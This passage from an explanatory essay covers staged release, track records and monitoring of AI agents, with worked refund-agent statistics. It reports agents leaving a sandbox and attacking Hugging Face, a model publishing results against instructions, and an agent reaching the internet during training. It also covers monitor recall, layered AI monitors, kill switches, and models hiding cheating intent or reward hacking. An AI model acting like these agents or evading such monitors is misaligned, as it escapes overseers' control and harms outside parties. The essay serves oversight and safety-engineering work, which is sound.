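A team can loosen its release rules without noticing if it extends a stage after a failure. Suppose the retailer wants to show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 and plans for 3,000 clean requests. The agent fails once, so the retailer extends the stage to 4,740 requests, the right number for a test designed from the start to allow one failure. After a second failure, it extends the stage again, to 6,300. An agent with a true failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 has a 5% chance of passing the first test, but about a 9% chance of passing at least one of the three.

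The same arithmetic can set a stopping rule. If the agent made wrongful payments on 1 in 1,000 requests, the retailer would see eight or more in 3,000 requests only about 1% of the time, so it might pause the release at the eighth. For a severe failure, such as disclosing another customer's address, it would pause at the first.

Someone also has to decide whether an agent keeps running while an alert is investigated. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets a default for alerts about the company's most important security boundaries: staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can quickly establish that the alert is false. Requiring proof of a breach first would leave the agent running during the investigation.

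Anthropic has described a plan that sends a model back further. If its researchers see warning signs, they look for the cause, rewind the last part of training as far as necessary and try again. They repeat this until the model appears well aligned, or change plans if attempts keep failing in the same way. As with the retailer's extensions, testing more versions makes it more likely that one passes by luck. A fresh set of tests for the final version would reduce that risk.

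OpenAI now wants similar rules to apply before a model is finished. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which the company published in September 2026, argues that developers should need structured safety documentation to continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. (In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and software rewards its successes.) According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, one of the guidelines is to track how often models recognise tests and set levels at which a run cannot go ahead. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation.

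### How a clean stage can justify a larger one

Test flights before certification can't provide enough evidence to cover an aircraft type's whole life. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) notes that one type may make between 100 million and a billion flights, while those tests might provide only 1,000. A regulator can instead ask for confidence in the first six months, when few aircraft are in service, and then use the clean record from those months to support confidence in the next six, when the fleet is larger.

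Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini formalised this idea for self-driving cars in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* describes their method as combining staged deployment with a conservative Bayesian lower bound on the chance of no failures over a limited future period. The bound tightens as safe operation accumulates.

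A simplified version for the refund agent shows how the bound behaves. Suppose the retailer has inspected the access controls and is 90% confident that the agent cannot disclose another customer's data at all. It has no view about the other 10%, in which the agent leaks data at some unknown rate *q*. After *r* clean requests, the chance of another *n* is

[0.9 + 0.1 × (1 − *q*)^(*r* + *n*)] / [0.9 + 0.1 × (1 − *q*)^*r*]

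To be conservative, the retailer tries every value of *q* and keeps the lowest result. The table gives the lowest result after 3,000 clean requests for each of two levels of initial confidence.

| Size of the next stage | Starting at 90% confidence | Starting at 50% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 300 requests | at least 99.6% | at least 97.4% |
| 3,000 requests | at least 97.4% | at least 82.8% |
| 30,000 requests | at least 92.7% | at least 59.6% |
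| 300,000 requests | at least 90.5% | at least 51.6% |

The clean record strongly supports a stage much smaller than itself but gives almost no support to one a hundred times as large, where confidence falls nearly to its starting level. If each new stage is as large as the whole record so far, the retailer can keep its confidence at 97.4% each time, and about seven such stages take it from 3,000 requests to more than 300,000. The remaining risk doesn't keep growing with the number of stages, because the retailer initially assigned only a 10% chance that the agent could leak anything.

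The argument requires initial confidence based on evidence other than the clean run. Without such evidence, it gives no assurance in the worst case. The agent must also stay the same, its failures must be independent, and someone must notice them. Finally, the argument assumes a real chance that the failure can never happen. That is plausible for a leak that access controls block, but not for a language model misjudging a refund. If a good agent instead fails on average once in a million requests, it has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 300,000.

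The next stage must also be no harder than the last. If this is in doubt, a longer record from the earlier stage can only partly compensate. In an example from *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, a self-driving car has completed 200 clean scenarios in a new area, and the assessor is 90% confident that the new area is no more dangerous than the old one. With no record from the old area, confidence in the car is 84.4%. A thousand clean scenarios in the old area raise it to 89.9%, where it levels off.

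### How OpenAI has staged its releases

OpenAI released the language model GPT-2 in stages in 2019 because it feared people would use it to mass-produce misleading text. It published the smallest of four versions in February and the largest in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. Anyone could download each version, so the stages limited how capable the available model was rather than who could use it. OpenAI could hold back the next version, but it couldn't recall one that people had already downloaded.

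A developer can still withdraw an agent that runs on its own servers. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had withdrawn its staff's access to an unreleased model, built for long tasks, over safety concerns. According to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, the model had ignored an instruction to keep its benchmark results private and posted them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. OpenAI later restored access. Internal use revealed the problem before any customer had the model, although the results were already public.

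OpenAI limited both who could use GPT-6 Astra and what they could use it for. In August, the company had concluded that the model might reach Critical, the highest level of cyber capability in its *Preparedness Framework*, a policy on severe risks. The policy requires adequate safeguards before release for models at the level below, High, and also during development for Critical models. OpenAI began giving Astra to selected organisations on 3 September and planned to open it to paying ChatGPT users in the following days. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and a separate programme gives vetted security specialists fuller access.

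OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides the whole process into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model can advance only after a safety review of both the model and its safeguards. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes the stages in detail:

- In research, OpenAI trains and tests the model in isolation and relies mainly on containment and monitoring, because it doesn't yet trust the model's behaviour.
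- Before internal deployment, it tests whether the model gets round restrictions and replays logs from its coding agent. Staff can then give the model access to the internet, their Slack messages, source code and internal systems.
- Before external deployment, it runs more safety tests and reviews the alerts from internal use. Outside organisations also test the most capable models.

OpenAI calls the move to internal deployment a major change in risk. The model can then affect the systems the company uses to build and run its other models, so a failure there can do more damage than many failures in a customer's chat. The company also decides whether to advance. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leaders can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees them.

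### When tests reach real systems

Sandboxed testing comes first because it should put nobody outside the sandbox at risk. In July 2026, however, during a test of their cyber skills, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools. METR, a research organisation that investigated the attack, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. The main agent was a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, 日本時事新聞 reports.

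On 20 September an agent in training gained limited access to the internet and sent a question to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated. There may have been many more incidents. California's lawsuit against OpenAI alleges 80, of differing severity, that showed a "loss of control", including the Hugging Face attack, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The article also mentions the hacking of an Australian government website. AISI also had an incident in its own testing, which led it to investigate Mythos 5.

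Transformer reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared the Hugging Face attack to a new aircraft crashing on a test flight and hitting people who never boarded it. In some ways a test is riskier than normal use. The model may not have finished its safety training, and researchers sometimes run far more agents together than customers do, as when OpenAI used 10,000 agents on one mathematical problem. Testers may also switch off safeguards and choose tasks that provoke failures. If the retailer's sandbox were connected to the live payment system by mistake, the 500 tricky requests from the earlier example would cause 50 wrongful payments in an afternoon. An agent with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would take five days of full release to make that many.

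METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argued that regulators should stop treating an unreleased model as safe. Staff can misuse it, it can misbehave when the developer uses it internally, and thieves can steal its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. METR therefore called for testing dangerous capabilities earlier in development. If those tests are dangerous, the developer needs strong containment before it knows how capable the model is.

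Containment makes tests less realistic, though. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without a live internet connection, so an agent that searches the web has to practise on substitutes for the live web. Models may recognise that these aren't real, and OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* warns that environments that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next.

It is hard to predict how an agent's behaviour will change between isolated tests and real use. OpenAI found that models which often reasoned about oversight respected warnings more in real use than in comparable tests, the opposite of what many researchers would expect. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so a developer could use an isolated test to choose between two agents but have little idea how often the chosen one will fail.

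Shadow mode avoids part of this conflict because the agent sees real requests but can't act on them. It works best when the request contains all the information the agent needs. An agent that has to look things up must send queries to other systems, and even a search can disclose a customer's name or add load to someone else's server.

### What early stages miss

Early users in a staged release are rarely typical. Staff know how the product works, and volunteers tend to be keen and forgiving. The retailer can avoid much of this bias by choosing the 1% of requests at random, but a random 1% still can't show how behaviour would change in a larger release.

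A limited release may not reveal how vulnerable an agent is to fraud. Suppose a fraudster finds a story that always gets $50 from the agent and never from a clerk. When the agent handles a random 1% of requests, the story earns an average of $0.50 per attempt, which is hardly worth the effort. At full release it earns $50 every time, and the fraudster can sell it to others. Because real fraudsters have little reason to look for such stories during a limited release, the retailer would have to pay its own testers to do so.

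Other failures take time to discover. If auditors find wrongful payments 45 days after they happen, a 30-day limited release will end before they have found any. The retailer should count only requests more than 45 days old, so it needs 75 days to build an audited record of 3,000. Some harms take even longer to appear. Customers who learn that the agent rejects most first claims may stop making honest ones, and it could take a year for the retailer to see this in its sales.

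But competition pushes developers towards shorter stages. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* collects what developers have published about how long outside testers had with new models. METR received GPT-5 four weeks before its release in August 2025, the longest documented period for a recent model. That roughly matches the 20 business days the EU's code of practice considers appropriate for most evaluations, but it is shorter than the retailer's month at 1% of traffic. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI accepts its stricter process will slow its releases.

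Waiting can cost more than the harm it prevents. If the refund agent saves $2 on each request it takes over from a clerk, keeping it at 1% of requests for a month instead of releasing it fully costs the retailer $594,000 in savings. Even if the agent failed on 1% of requests, it would make only 3,000 wrongful payments in a month at full release, costing at most $150,000 under the $50 cap. On those figures, a short limited release makes business sense.

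If the agent leaked customers' data, the customers would bear most of the harm, while the retailer would still keep the savings. A company under competitive pressure therefore has a reason to move to the next stage sooner than its customers would want. This is the main argument for having someone other than the developer set a minimum length for some stages.

### A minimum wait before internal use

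Anna Wang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes a minimum waiting period before a model moves from sandboxed testing to internal deployment. During training, the developer saves copies of the model called checkpoints. For each checkpoint it wants to use, it would send an auditor a hash, a short code calculated from the model's exact weights. The developer could then use that checkpoint only for safety testing until a fixed number of days had passed. Wang suggests lawmakers start with ten days and possibly raise the number to 90.

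The rule would apply to a family of models once any of its checkpoints was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. Models below a set level of capability would be exempt. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named checkpoint early to deal with a specific incident. For example, a developer might need a corrected model to counter a harmful one already causing damage.

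Wang considered a stricter version that would also make the developer stop training during the wait. She rejected it partly because developers would save fewer checkpoints for testing, and because improvements in method would build up during the delay and arrive together afterwards. Her version lets training continue, but any further training changes the weights and therefore the hash, so the final checkpoint still has to wait the full period. The wait mainly hampers the developer's own research, which has to carry on with an older model.

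Dario Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, calls in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* for legislation that includes speed limits on the use of AI to build its successors. He proposes that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model for AI research, and Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, put these waits into a forecasting model of AI progress. In their forecasts, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The delays were limited because researchers continued to work with the best model already in use.

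Gould and Bostock find these delays disappointingly short, since Amodei had hoped to gain a year or two. For testing, the same result is encouraging, because it suggests that developers could have two months to examine each model without losing much progress. Both readings depend on one forecasting model of a process that nobody has observed. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) judge that capping the computing power used to make models more capable is as good as a wait or slightly better. But they compare the two as ways to slow development, and a cap doesn't guarantee any time for testing.

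Outsiders would also need to check that a developer had waited. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Anthropic itself decides which work counts as safety research and is therefore exempt from its 14-day rule. Wang's rule is easier to check, because it bans all internal use except safety testing, and the hash establishes the date and the exact model. A hash can't show whether staff used the model secretly, so an auditor would need access to the company's records or people on site. Anthropic has begun working with evaluators who have access similar to its employees' and who could check this.

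Waiting before internal use also closes a gap left by rules that cover only public release. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* warns against delaying public release unless developers also delay development and internal use. Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public* goes further and proposes that developers use only publicly released models for their own research. That would end the secrecy around internal models, but it would also reverse the order of the stages, because a developer in a hurry to use a new model would have to release it to everyone first.

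Wang leaves several details open, including the penalty for wrongly claiming that a model is exempt and how quickly a public body must confirm an emergency release. She also treats the length of the wait as adjustable, and it could end when a model meets some condition instead of on a fixed date. More computing power can't fully replace calendar time. In 14 days a developer can run thousands of copies of an agent side by side, but none of them will show a failure that develops only after three weeks of continuous work. For this reason, Wang expects that the wait will need to be longer as more capable models develop problems that involve long tasks, memory or large groups of agents.

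## Monitoring after release and the effect of updates

Once the refund agent is live, each request it decides adds to its track record only if the retailer logs it and finds out whether the decision was right. This monitoring has to continue for as long as the agent is in use, because the record can go out of date when the retailer updates the agent, and sometimes when nobody has changed anything.

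### Turning use into a record

The retailer should log every request, including the uneventful ones, because they belong in the task count. Pan and colleagues recommend that each log link the task to the agent's exact configuration, the information it retrieved, the tools it used, the permission checks, any human intervention and the effects on other systems. Staff can later add how severe a failure was and how they fixed it. An entry for the refund agent might show that version 7 requested one photograph and decided a $32 damage claim, a clerk confirmed the decision, the retailer paid, and an audit found no fault. The retailer needs the version and the kind of claim to work out later which part of the record still applies.

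An agent that can edit files may also be able to edit its own log. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI's September guidelines for training recommend storing agents' transcripts so that nobody can change them afterwards.

Several kinds of check can find failures. A fixed rule can flag any second payment on the same order. A monitor, often another AI model, can read the whole trajectory and look for steps that are ordinary individually but don't fit the task, such as opening five customers' accounts to pay one refund. Pan and colleagues want checks to run before an action takes effect and the response to match the risk, from extra logging to a complete stop.

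Users' reactions can help too. OpenAI describes using reasoning models to look for subtle signs in a conversation that the model did something wrong, even when the user hasn't noticed. For the refund agent, this should catch wrongful refusals better than wrongful payments, since a customer who receives money by mistake has little reason to sound unhappy.

Human reviewers then decide which alerts are real failures, and false alarms can take up most of their time. Suppose the agent handles 10,000 requests a day and makes ten wrongful payments, and the monitor flags nine of them along with 1% of the sound decisions. The reviewers would receive about 109 alerts a day, of which nine are real. If the monitor flagged 10% of the sound decisions, they would receive about 1,000 and might stop reading them carefully.

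### Why missed failures weaken a clean record

Monitor recall, *r*, is the share of real failures that monitoring detects. If the agent fails at rate *p*, the retailer sees failures at the lower rate *p* × *r*. A run of *n* requests without a detected failure therefore limits *p* × *r* to about 3/*n*, and the upper bound on the true failure rate is

*p* ≈ 3/(*nr*)

| Monitor recall | Bound after 3,000 requests with no detected failure | Wrongful payments a day at full release | Requests needed to support 1 in 1,000 |
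|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 | up to 10 | 3,000 |
| 50% | 1 in 500 | up to 20 | 6,000 |
| 20% | 1 in 200 | up to 50 | 15,000 |
| 5% | 1 in 50 | up to 200 | 60,000 |

A retailer that doesn't know its monitor's recall can't tell which row of the table applies to it. It could estimate recall by planting known failures. If staff add 20 invented wrongful payments to the log and the monitor flags all 20, the zero-failure formula gives a miss rate below about 14%, or recall above about 86%. But staff can only plant failures they have thought of, and those may be easier to spot than real ones.

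Auditing a random sample of the requests that the monitor passed avoids this problem but takes more work. Suppose the monitor flagged 150 confirmed wrongful payments in 300,000 requests. Clerks then check a random 3,000 of the requests it didn't flag and find three more wrongful payments. That scales up to about 300 missed wrongful payments, so the monitor's recall is about 150 out of 450, or 33%. Because this estimate is based on only three missed cases, the true recall could be anywhere from about 15% to 71%.

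Checking the monitor against failures people have already reported is less informative. *How we monitor internal coding agents*, a March 2026 post by an OpenAI researcher, describes a company monitor that had caught everything employees reported, and more. One reader called this a low bar. Employees report the failures they notice, and a monitor could catch all of those while missing most of the rest.

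The post also mentions that different monitors, including older models, check every run at OpenAI. Overlap between monitors gives another estimate of recall. If one monitor finds 40 of the refund agent's failures, another finds 50, and 20 are on both lists, then the first monitor found 20 of the second's 50, which suggests that its recall is 40% and that there are about 100 failures in total. This estimate assumes that the monitors miss failures independently. If both miss the same trick, the true total is higher.

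Recall can also differ by kind of failure. A monitor might catch 95% of double payments but only 10% of payments to fraudsters. In that case, 3,000 requests without a detected fraud would support an upper bound no lower than 1 in 100 on the rate of fraudulent payments, even if the monitor's average recall were much higher.

### OpenAI's figures on detection and response

OpenAI has published some of the most detailed figures on how quickly a developer can detect and stop a misbehaving agent. The figures are self-reported and concern the company's research and internal use more than its customers' agents.

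OpenAI expanded its monitoring after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face*, the incident began in evaluations where the company's misbehaviour monitors weren't running. The monitors' recall in those evaluations was therefore zero. Gaps in coverage reduce recall in proportion, so a monitor that catches 90% of failures in the work it covers, but covers only half the work, catches 45% overall.

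The expanded system covers every reinforcement learning run and evaluation for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, as well as all internal use of the coding agent Codex, The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports. It has four layers:

- Small classifiers called activation probes look for worrying patterns in the model's internal activity.
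- An AI reviewer reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use.
- An investigating agent reconstructs the sequence of events from the full transcripts.
- For sensitive work, an automated investigation compares the transcripts with network records before deciding whether to alert a person.

If each layer passes on only what it finds suspicious, a failure reaches a person only when every layer flags it. Layers that catch 95%, 90% and 90% of the failures they receive have a combined recall of only 77%. This is a reason to tune the first layer to flag more activity, even if it raises many false alarms. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking*, OpenAI tunes its probes this way and also sends the next layer a random 5% of the activity the probes don't flag. That sample works like the clerks' audit of unflagged requests, except that the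 check is done by another model, which has blind spots too. Codex traffic inside the company and the most advanced training runs skip the probes and go straight to the reviewer.

All this has a price. In August OpenAI estimated that monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covered.

To test the new system, OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from the July incident. Business Today reports that in the replay, an alert reached the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI believes this would have given staff time to intervene. Diario TI points out that the replay is the company's own reconstruction and that nobody has published an independent check of it.

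The replay is good evidence that the new monitors would have caught this incident, but weak evidence about their recall, because OpenAI already knew what kind of failure the replay contained. Even if it hadn't known, one detection out of one would support only the claim that recall is at least 5%. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) also lists broader checks, including simulated attacks, audits of current internal traffic and red-teaming, in which testers try to defeat the monitors.

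In September, an OpenAI agent in training reached the internet. Monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI expected the run to stop automatically, but it didn't, and staff were confused about whether it should have. They shut it down by hand about 2.5 hours later, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*.

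In November OpenAI introduced a central system for stopping research jobs. The company's *Control Room* gives a limit of 35 seconds between a decision to intervene and the end of the model's output. The system blocks the model from sending the job any more output, so it doesn't rely on the job to shut itself down. Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* that the system refuses all requests if it fails. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI has not published independent test results for the system, how often it has stopped a job, or how many of those stops were false alarms.

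The 35 seconds needed to stop the agent is only the last part of the response. At 10,000 requests a day, the refund agent decides about seven a minute. If it began paying every request wrongly, and the fault took 15 minutes to detect, a person took another three minutes to look and stopping the agent took 35 seconds, it would make about 130 wrongful payments. If staff took another 2.5 hours to decide whether to stop it, it would make over 1,000 more. Settling in advance who may stop the agent, and on what evidence, would help a retailer more than a faster switch.

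### Supervisors change too

People supervise an agent differently once they are used to it. In February 2026 Anthropic published a study of how people work with Claude Code, its coding agent. New users let the agent run without approving any of its actions in about 20% of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps versus 5% for new users.

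Anthropic interprets these two seemingly contradictory trends as a change of strategy. A new user who approves each action beforehand has little need to interrupt, while an experienced user lets the agent work and steps in when something seems wrong.

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)* reports that, among the longest-running sessions, the time Claude Code worked before stopping rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months. The increase was smooth across model releases, whereas better models alone would probably have caused a jump with each release. Anthropic therefore concludes that people were also giving existing models more freedom.

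*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, reprinted by The Greek Courier, 2026) describes how users' supervision of Claude Code varies with experience, but doesn't establish why. Growing trust is one possible reason. Claude Code asks for approval of every action by default, and Anthropic acknowledges that some users may simply have been adjusting the settings to suit preferences they already had. People who reach 750 sessions may also differ from those who give up after ten.

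For a track record, the effect of reduced checking matters more than its cause. Suppose the refund agent wrongly approves 1% of requests, or 100 a day. At first the clerks let 20% of requests through unchecked and catch 90% of the errors in the rest, so they stop 72 wrongful payments a day and 28 go out. Months later, they let 40% through unchecked, so they stop 54 and 46 go out. Wrongful payments have risen by nearly two-thirds, although the agent hasn't changed. A manager who counts the clerks' corrections as the agent's failures would see a drop of a quarter and conclude that the agent was improving.

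Interruptions can make an agent look less reliable than it is. A developer that counted each interruption as a failure would conclude that Claude Code is almost twice as unreliable with experienced users as with new ones.

Approval rates are also a poor measure of success. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports that users approve 93% of Claude Code's permission requests. A rate that high could mean that nearly all the requests are sound or that users have stopped reading them.

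Replacing the human supervisor with an automated one changes the record more abruptly. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes an option in Codex that has a separate agent approve or reject actions outside the sandbox. In its example of 10,000 actions from internal use, 720 went outside the sandbox, and each would have waited for a person in manual mode. The reviewing agent approved 713 and rejected seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the rejections and stopped to ask the user after three.

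The same agent doing the same work stopped for a person three times, down from 720. Trębacz and colleagues report that the reviewer still catches many of the actions people would want stopped, but this doesn't establish how many it misses. Constant requests for approval are also risky, though, because they drive users to a mode in which the environment enforces no rules, so the realistic alternative to an imperfect reviewer may be no reviewer.

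To keep these changes from distorting the agent's record, the retailer can log how each request was supervised and count the agent's wrong decisions separately from the wrongful payments that went out. Every month, it also needs to audit a fixed share of requests, chosen at random, to the same standard, whether or not a clerk has already checked them.

### What survives each kind of change

Pan and colleagues argue that evidence about reliability applies only to the exact configuration that produced it. Whenever a model, prompt, tool or workflow changes, they want the developer to document the change and retest the parts it affects. The amount of work depends on the change.

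| Change | Evidence that carries over | What needs new evidence |
|---|---|---|
| New model | The mix of requests, the test cases, the list of past failures | Failure rates on every kind of request, and monitor recall |
| New scaffold or tool | The same, plus failure rates where the agent works as before | Requests that use the changed part, and a sample of the rest |
| New permissions | Failure rates on actions the agent could already take | The newly allowed actions, and the damage a failure can do |
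| New mix of tasks | Failure rates on familiar kinds of request | The new shares, and any new kinds of request |

Replacing the model invalidates more of the earlier evidence than any other update. The old model's failure rates become only a forecast of the new one's, though OpenAI found that such forecasts were often decent when it compared them with its simulations. The retailer also has to measure its monitor's recall again because, as OpenAI points out, a model that states its intention to cheat in its written reasoning is easier to monitor than one that leaves it out. Suppose the old refund agent made 20 wrongful payments a day and the monitor caught 80%, so the retailer recorded 16. If the new agent makes 30 and the monitor catches 40%, the retailer records 12, a quarter fewer than before, even though wrongful payments have risen by half.

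A new tool may undermine only part of the agent's record. If only damage claims use the tool that examines photographs, replacing it shouldn't affect claims about late parcels. But a language model reads the descriptions of all its tools before each decision, so it may start asking for photographs of parcels that never arrived. Engineers can't rule this out by tracing which parts depend on which, as they often can in conventional software, so the retailer has to check some late-parcel claims as well. A change to the scaffold's standing instructions applies to every request and deserves nearly as much suspicion as a new model.

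The agent's past decisions remain valid when it gets new permissions, but they may have succeeded partly because of the old restrictions, such as a sandbox. Logs of blocked attempts help show how much the restrictions contributed. If the $50 cap has blocked 40 wrongful refunds, the retailer has reason not to raise it. If it has blocked none, that is mildly reassuring, unless the agent knew about the cap and never tried to exceed it.

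A change in the mix of tasks can make an agent's record obsolete without any update, as when damage claims rose after a holiday in the earlier example. If the log includes each claim's type, the retailer can reweight the old results to match the new mix, as long as it has enough claims of each type and no new types have appeared. It should track each type's share of claims every week and decide in advance how large a shift will trigger a recalculation. An agent that saves memories between tasks can also change without an update.

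### Inheriting the record or starting again

Some developers will want an updated agent to keep its predecessor's record. Agents change so often that few would ever build a long record if every update reset it. Resetting the record would also discourage developers from fixing faults. A retailer that found a fault in its refund agent would have to give up the evidence from 300,000 requests to fix it, and might leave the fault in place. Most updates are also small, and their developers test them before release.

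The case for starting again is that a small chance of a bad update outweighs many good ones. The worst-case bound by Littlewood and colleagues showed this for one replacement, and a chain of updates makes it worse. If the retailer is 95% confident each month that the new version is no worse than the last, and these judgements are independent, its confidence that all 12 updates in a year were harmless is only 54%. The version in use in December could be much worse than the agent that earned the record. An update can also introduce a kind of failure that the old agent never had, as GPT-5.1 did with calculator hacking. The developer usually decides whether a change was small, and also has the most to gain from keeping the record.

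The objections to automatic inheritance seem stronger because they concern whether the failure rate is correct, while the arguments for it mostly concern the cost of checking. If the retailer can check more cheaply, it has less reason to inherit a record it hasn't checked.

### Comparing versions on the same tasks

Requalification, the repeat evaluation after a change, takes much less grading if the old and new versions of the agent run on the same requests. The new version's failure rate equals the old version's, plus the share of requests that only the new version gets wrong, minus the share that only the old version gets wrong. Both shares come from requests on which the two versions disagree, so evaluators only have to grade those.

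Suppose the retailer replays 30,000 past requests with both agents, and they disagree on 100. A clerk who checks 30 decisions an hour can grade those in under four hours, whereas grading all 30,000 would take 1,000 hours. The new agent makes 12 wrongful payments that the old one avoided and avoids 30 that the old one made. (The other 58 disagreements are wrongful refusals by one agent or the other.) The new agent therefore makes 18 fewer wrongful payments in 30,000 requests, an improvement of 0.06 percentage points. If the old agent's failure rate over its long record is 0.2%, the new agent's is about 0.14%, or 14 wrongful payments a day. Allowing for chance in the comparison, the daily number could be from about 10 to 18.

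The clerk should also read the 12 new failures individually. If all of them involve gift cards, the update has probably created a new fault, which the better average hides.

Some disagreement between the old and new agents is due to chance, because an agent may decide the same request differently on different runs. Running the old agent twice on the same requests shows how much disagreement to expect from chance. If the old and new agents disagree on 100 requests, that is unremarkable when the old agent's two runs differ on 80, but when they differ on only five, the update has changed the agent's behaviour considerably.

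Developers already compare versions on fixed tests. OpenAI, for example, tracks the same evaluations across model generations to find regressions on known problems. The retailer can add past requests from the log to these tests to cover ordinary cases, and keep replacing older requests with recent ones.

When a change affects only part of the work, targeted testing saves more. Suppose the refund agent has decided 30,000 requests without a failure, assuming the retailer would have noticed one, and 5% of them were damage claims that used the photograph tool. After replacing the tool, the retailer runs 300 new damage claims through the agent, also without a failure. At 95% confidence, the failure rate on damage claims is at most 1%, which adds up to 0.05% to the overall failure rate. The same calculation for the other 28,500 requests adds up to 0.01%. The total is at most 0.06%, or six wrongful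 payments a day, with at least 90% confidence because it combines two 95% bounds. Without the earlier record, the retailer would need about 3,800 requests without a failure, instead of 300, to reach the same bound at that confidence. The saving depends on the new tool leaving the other 95% of requests unaffected, so the retailer should first replay some of those requests through both versions.

Replays can't show how customers will respond to the new version, so the retailer still needs a limited release. It could send a random 10% of live requests to the new agent and the rest to the old one. If the same monitors and clerks check both versions, ideally without the clerks knowing which is which, a holiday rush or a lapse in the clerks' attention will affect both at once. The retailer could then attribute a lasting difference between the versions to the update, as long as the monitors catch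 the same share of each version's failures.

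## Whether agents improve with practice

An agent can also change between updates. If the refund agent saves notes on the requests it decides, the notes it has built up by request 100,000 may make it better or worse. In tests from 2026, agents that kept their experience usually did better than the same agents starting fresh, but the improvement was mostly modest and some agents got worse.

### Four kinds of improvement

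Suppose the refund agent looks up an order and gets an error because the order number needs a hyphen. It adds the hyphen and the lookup succeeds. Whether this helps with later requests depends on what the agent retains from this one.

| Kind of improvement | What changes | What remains for the next request |
|---|---|---|
| Adapting within one task | The text the model is working from | Nothing |
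| Carrying memory between tasks | Notes, logs or instructions stored outside the model | A note about the hyphen |
| Updating the weights from use | The model's own parameters | A model that tends to add the hyphen without a note |
| Replacement by a better model | The whole model | A model that may be better at guessing formats |

Most agents in use have frozen weights, meaning that the model's parameters don't change while it works. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) points out that such an agent, if it has no memory, must start from scratch on a request it resolved yesterday. Replacing the model with a new one doesn't count as practice, because the new model doesn't benefit from the old agent's work unless someone passes on the old agent's memory.

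The retailer can't tell these kinds of improvement apart by watching the monthly failure rate. If the rate falls from 0.2% to 0.1% in a year when the developer replaced the model twice, practice may have contributed nothing.

### Measuring gain

Gain is how much better an agent does with its accumulated experience than the same agent does starting fresh on the same task. If reward is the score for a task, then

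gain = reward with experience − reward starting fresh

Both runs use the same agent and tasks, so the difficulty of the tasks cancels out. An agent that starts with a high score has less room to improve, so researchers often divide the gain by the room available:

normalised gain = gain / (maximum reward − reward starting fresh)

Suppose a refund agent scores 0.50 starting fresh and 0.60 with experience, and the highest possible score is 0.90 because the policy is unclear on some requests. Its normalised gain is 0.10 / 0.40, or 0.25. A stronger agent that scores 0.70 both times has a gain of 0. The retailer should still prefer the stronger agent for now, because gain measures learning rather than quality.

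Normalised gain can also exaggerate small changes near the maximum. An agent that goes from 0.88 to 0.89 has a normalised gain of 0.50, twice that of the agent that went from 0.50 to 0.60, although its score rose by only a tenth as much.

### Continual Learning Bench

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built around this measure. It covers six domains: fixing software, querying a database, monitoring radio signals, estimating patients' survival, forecasting furniture sales and playing poker. In each domain, an agent works through 12 to 120 tasks. The tasks share patterns, such as a poker opponent's habits, that the agent can't know from its training and has to discover as it goes.

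In the database domain, the agent answers 40 questions about a collection of product reviews. The column names are obscure abbreviations, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for other goods. The agent can run up to 15 exploratory queries per question. A correct answer scores the fraction of the 15 queries the agent didn't use, and a wrong answer scores zero. An agent that remembers where to find verified purchases might need one query for a question that would take a fresh agent two or three.

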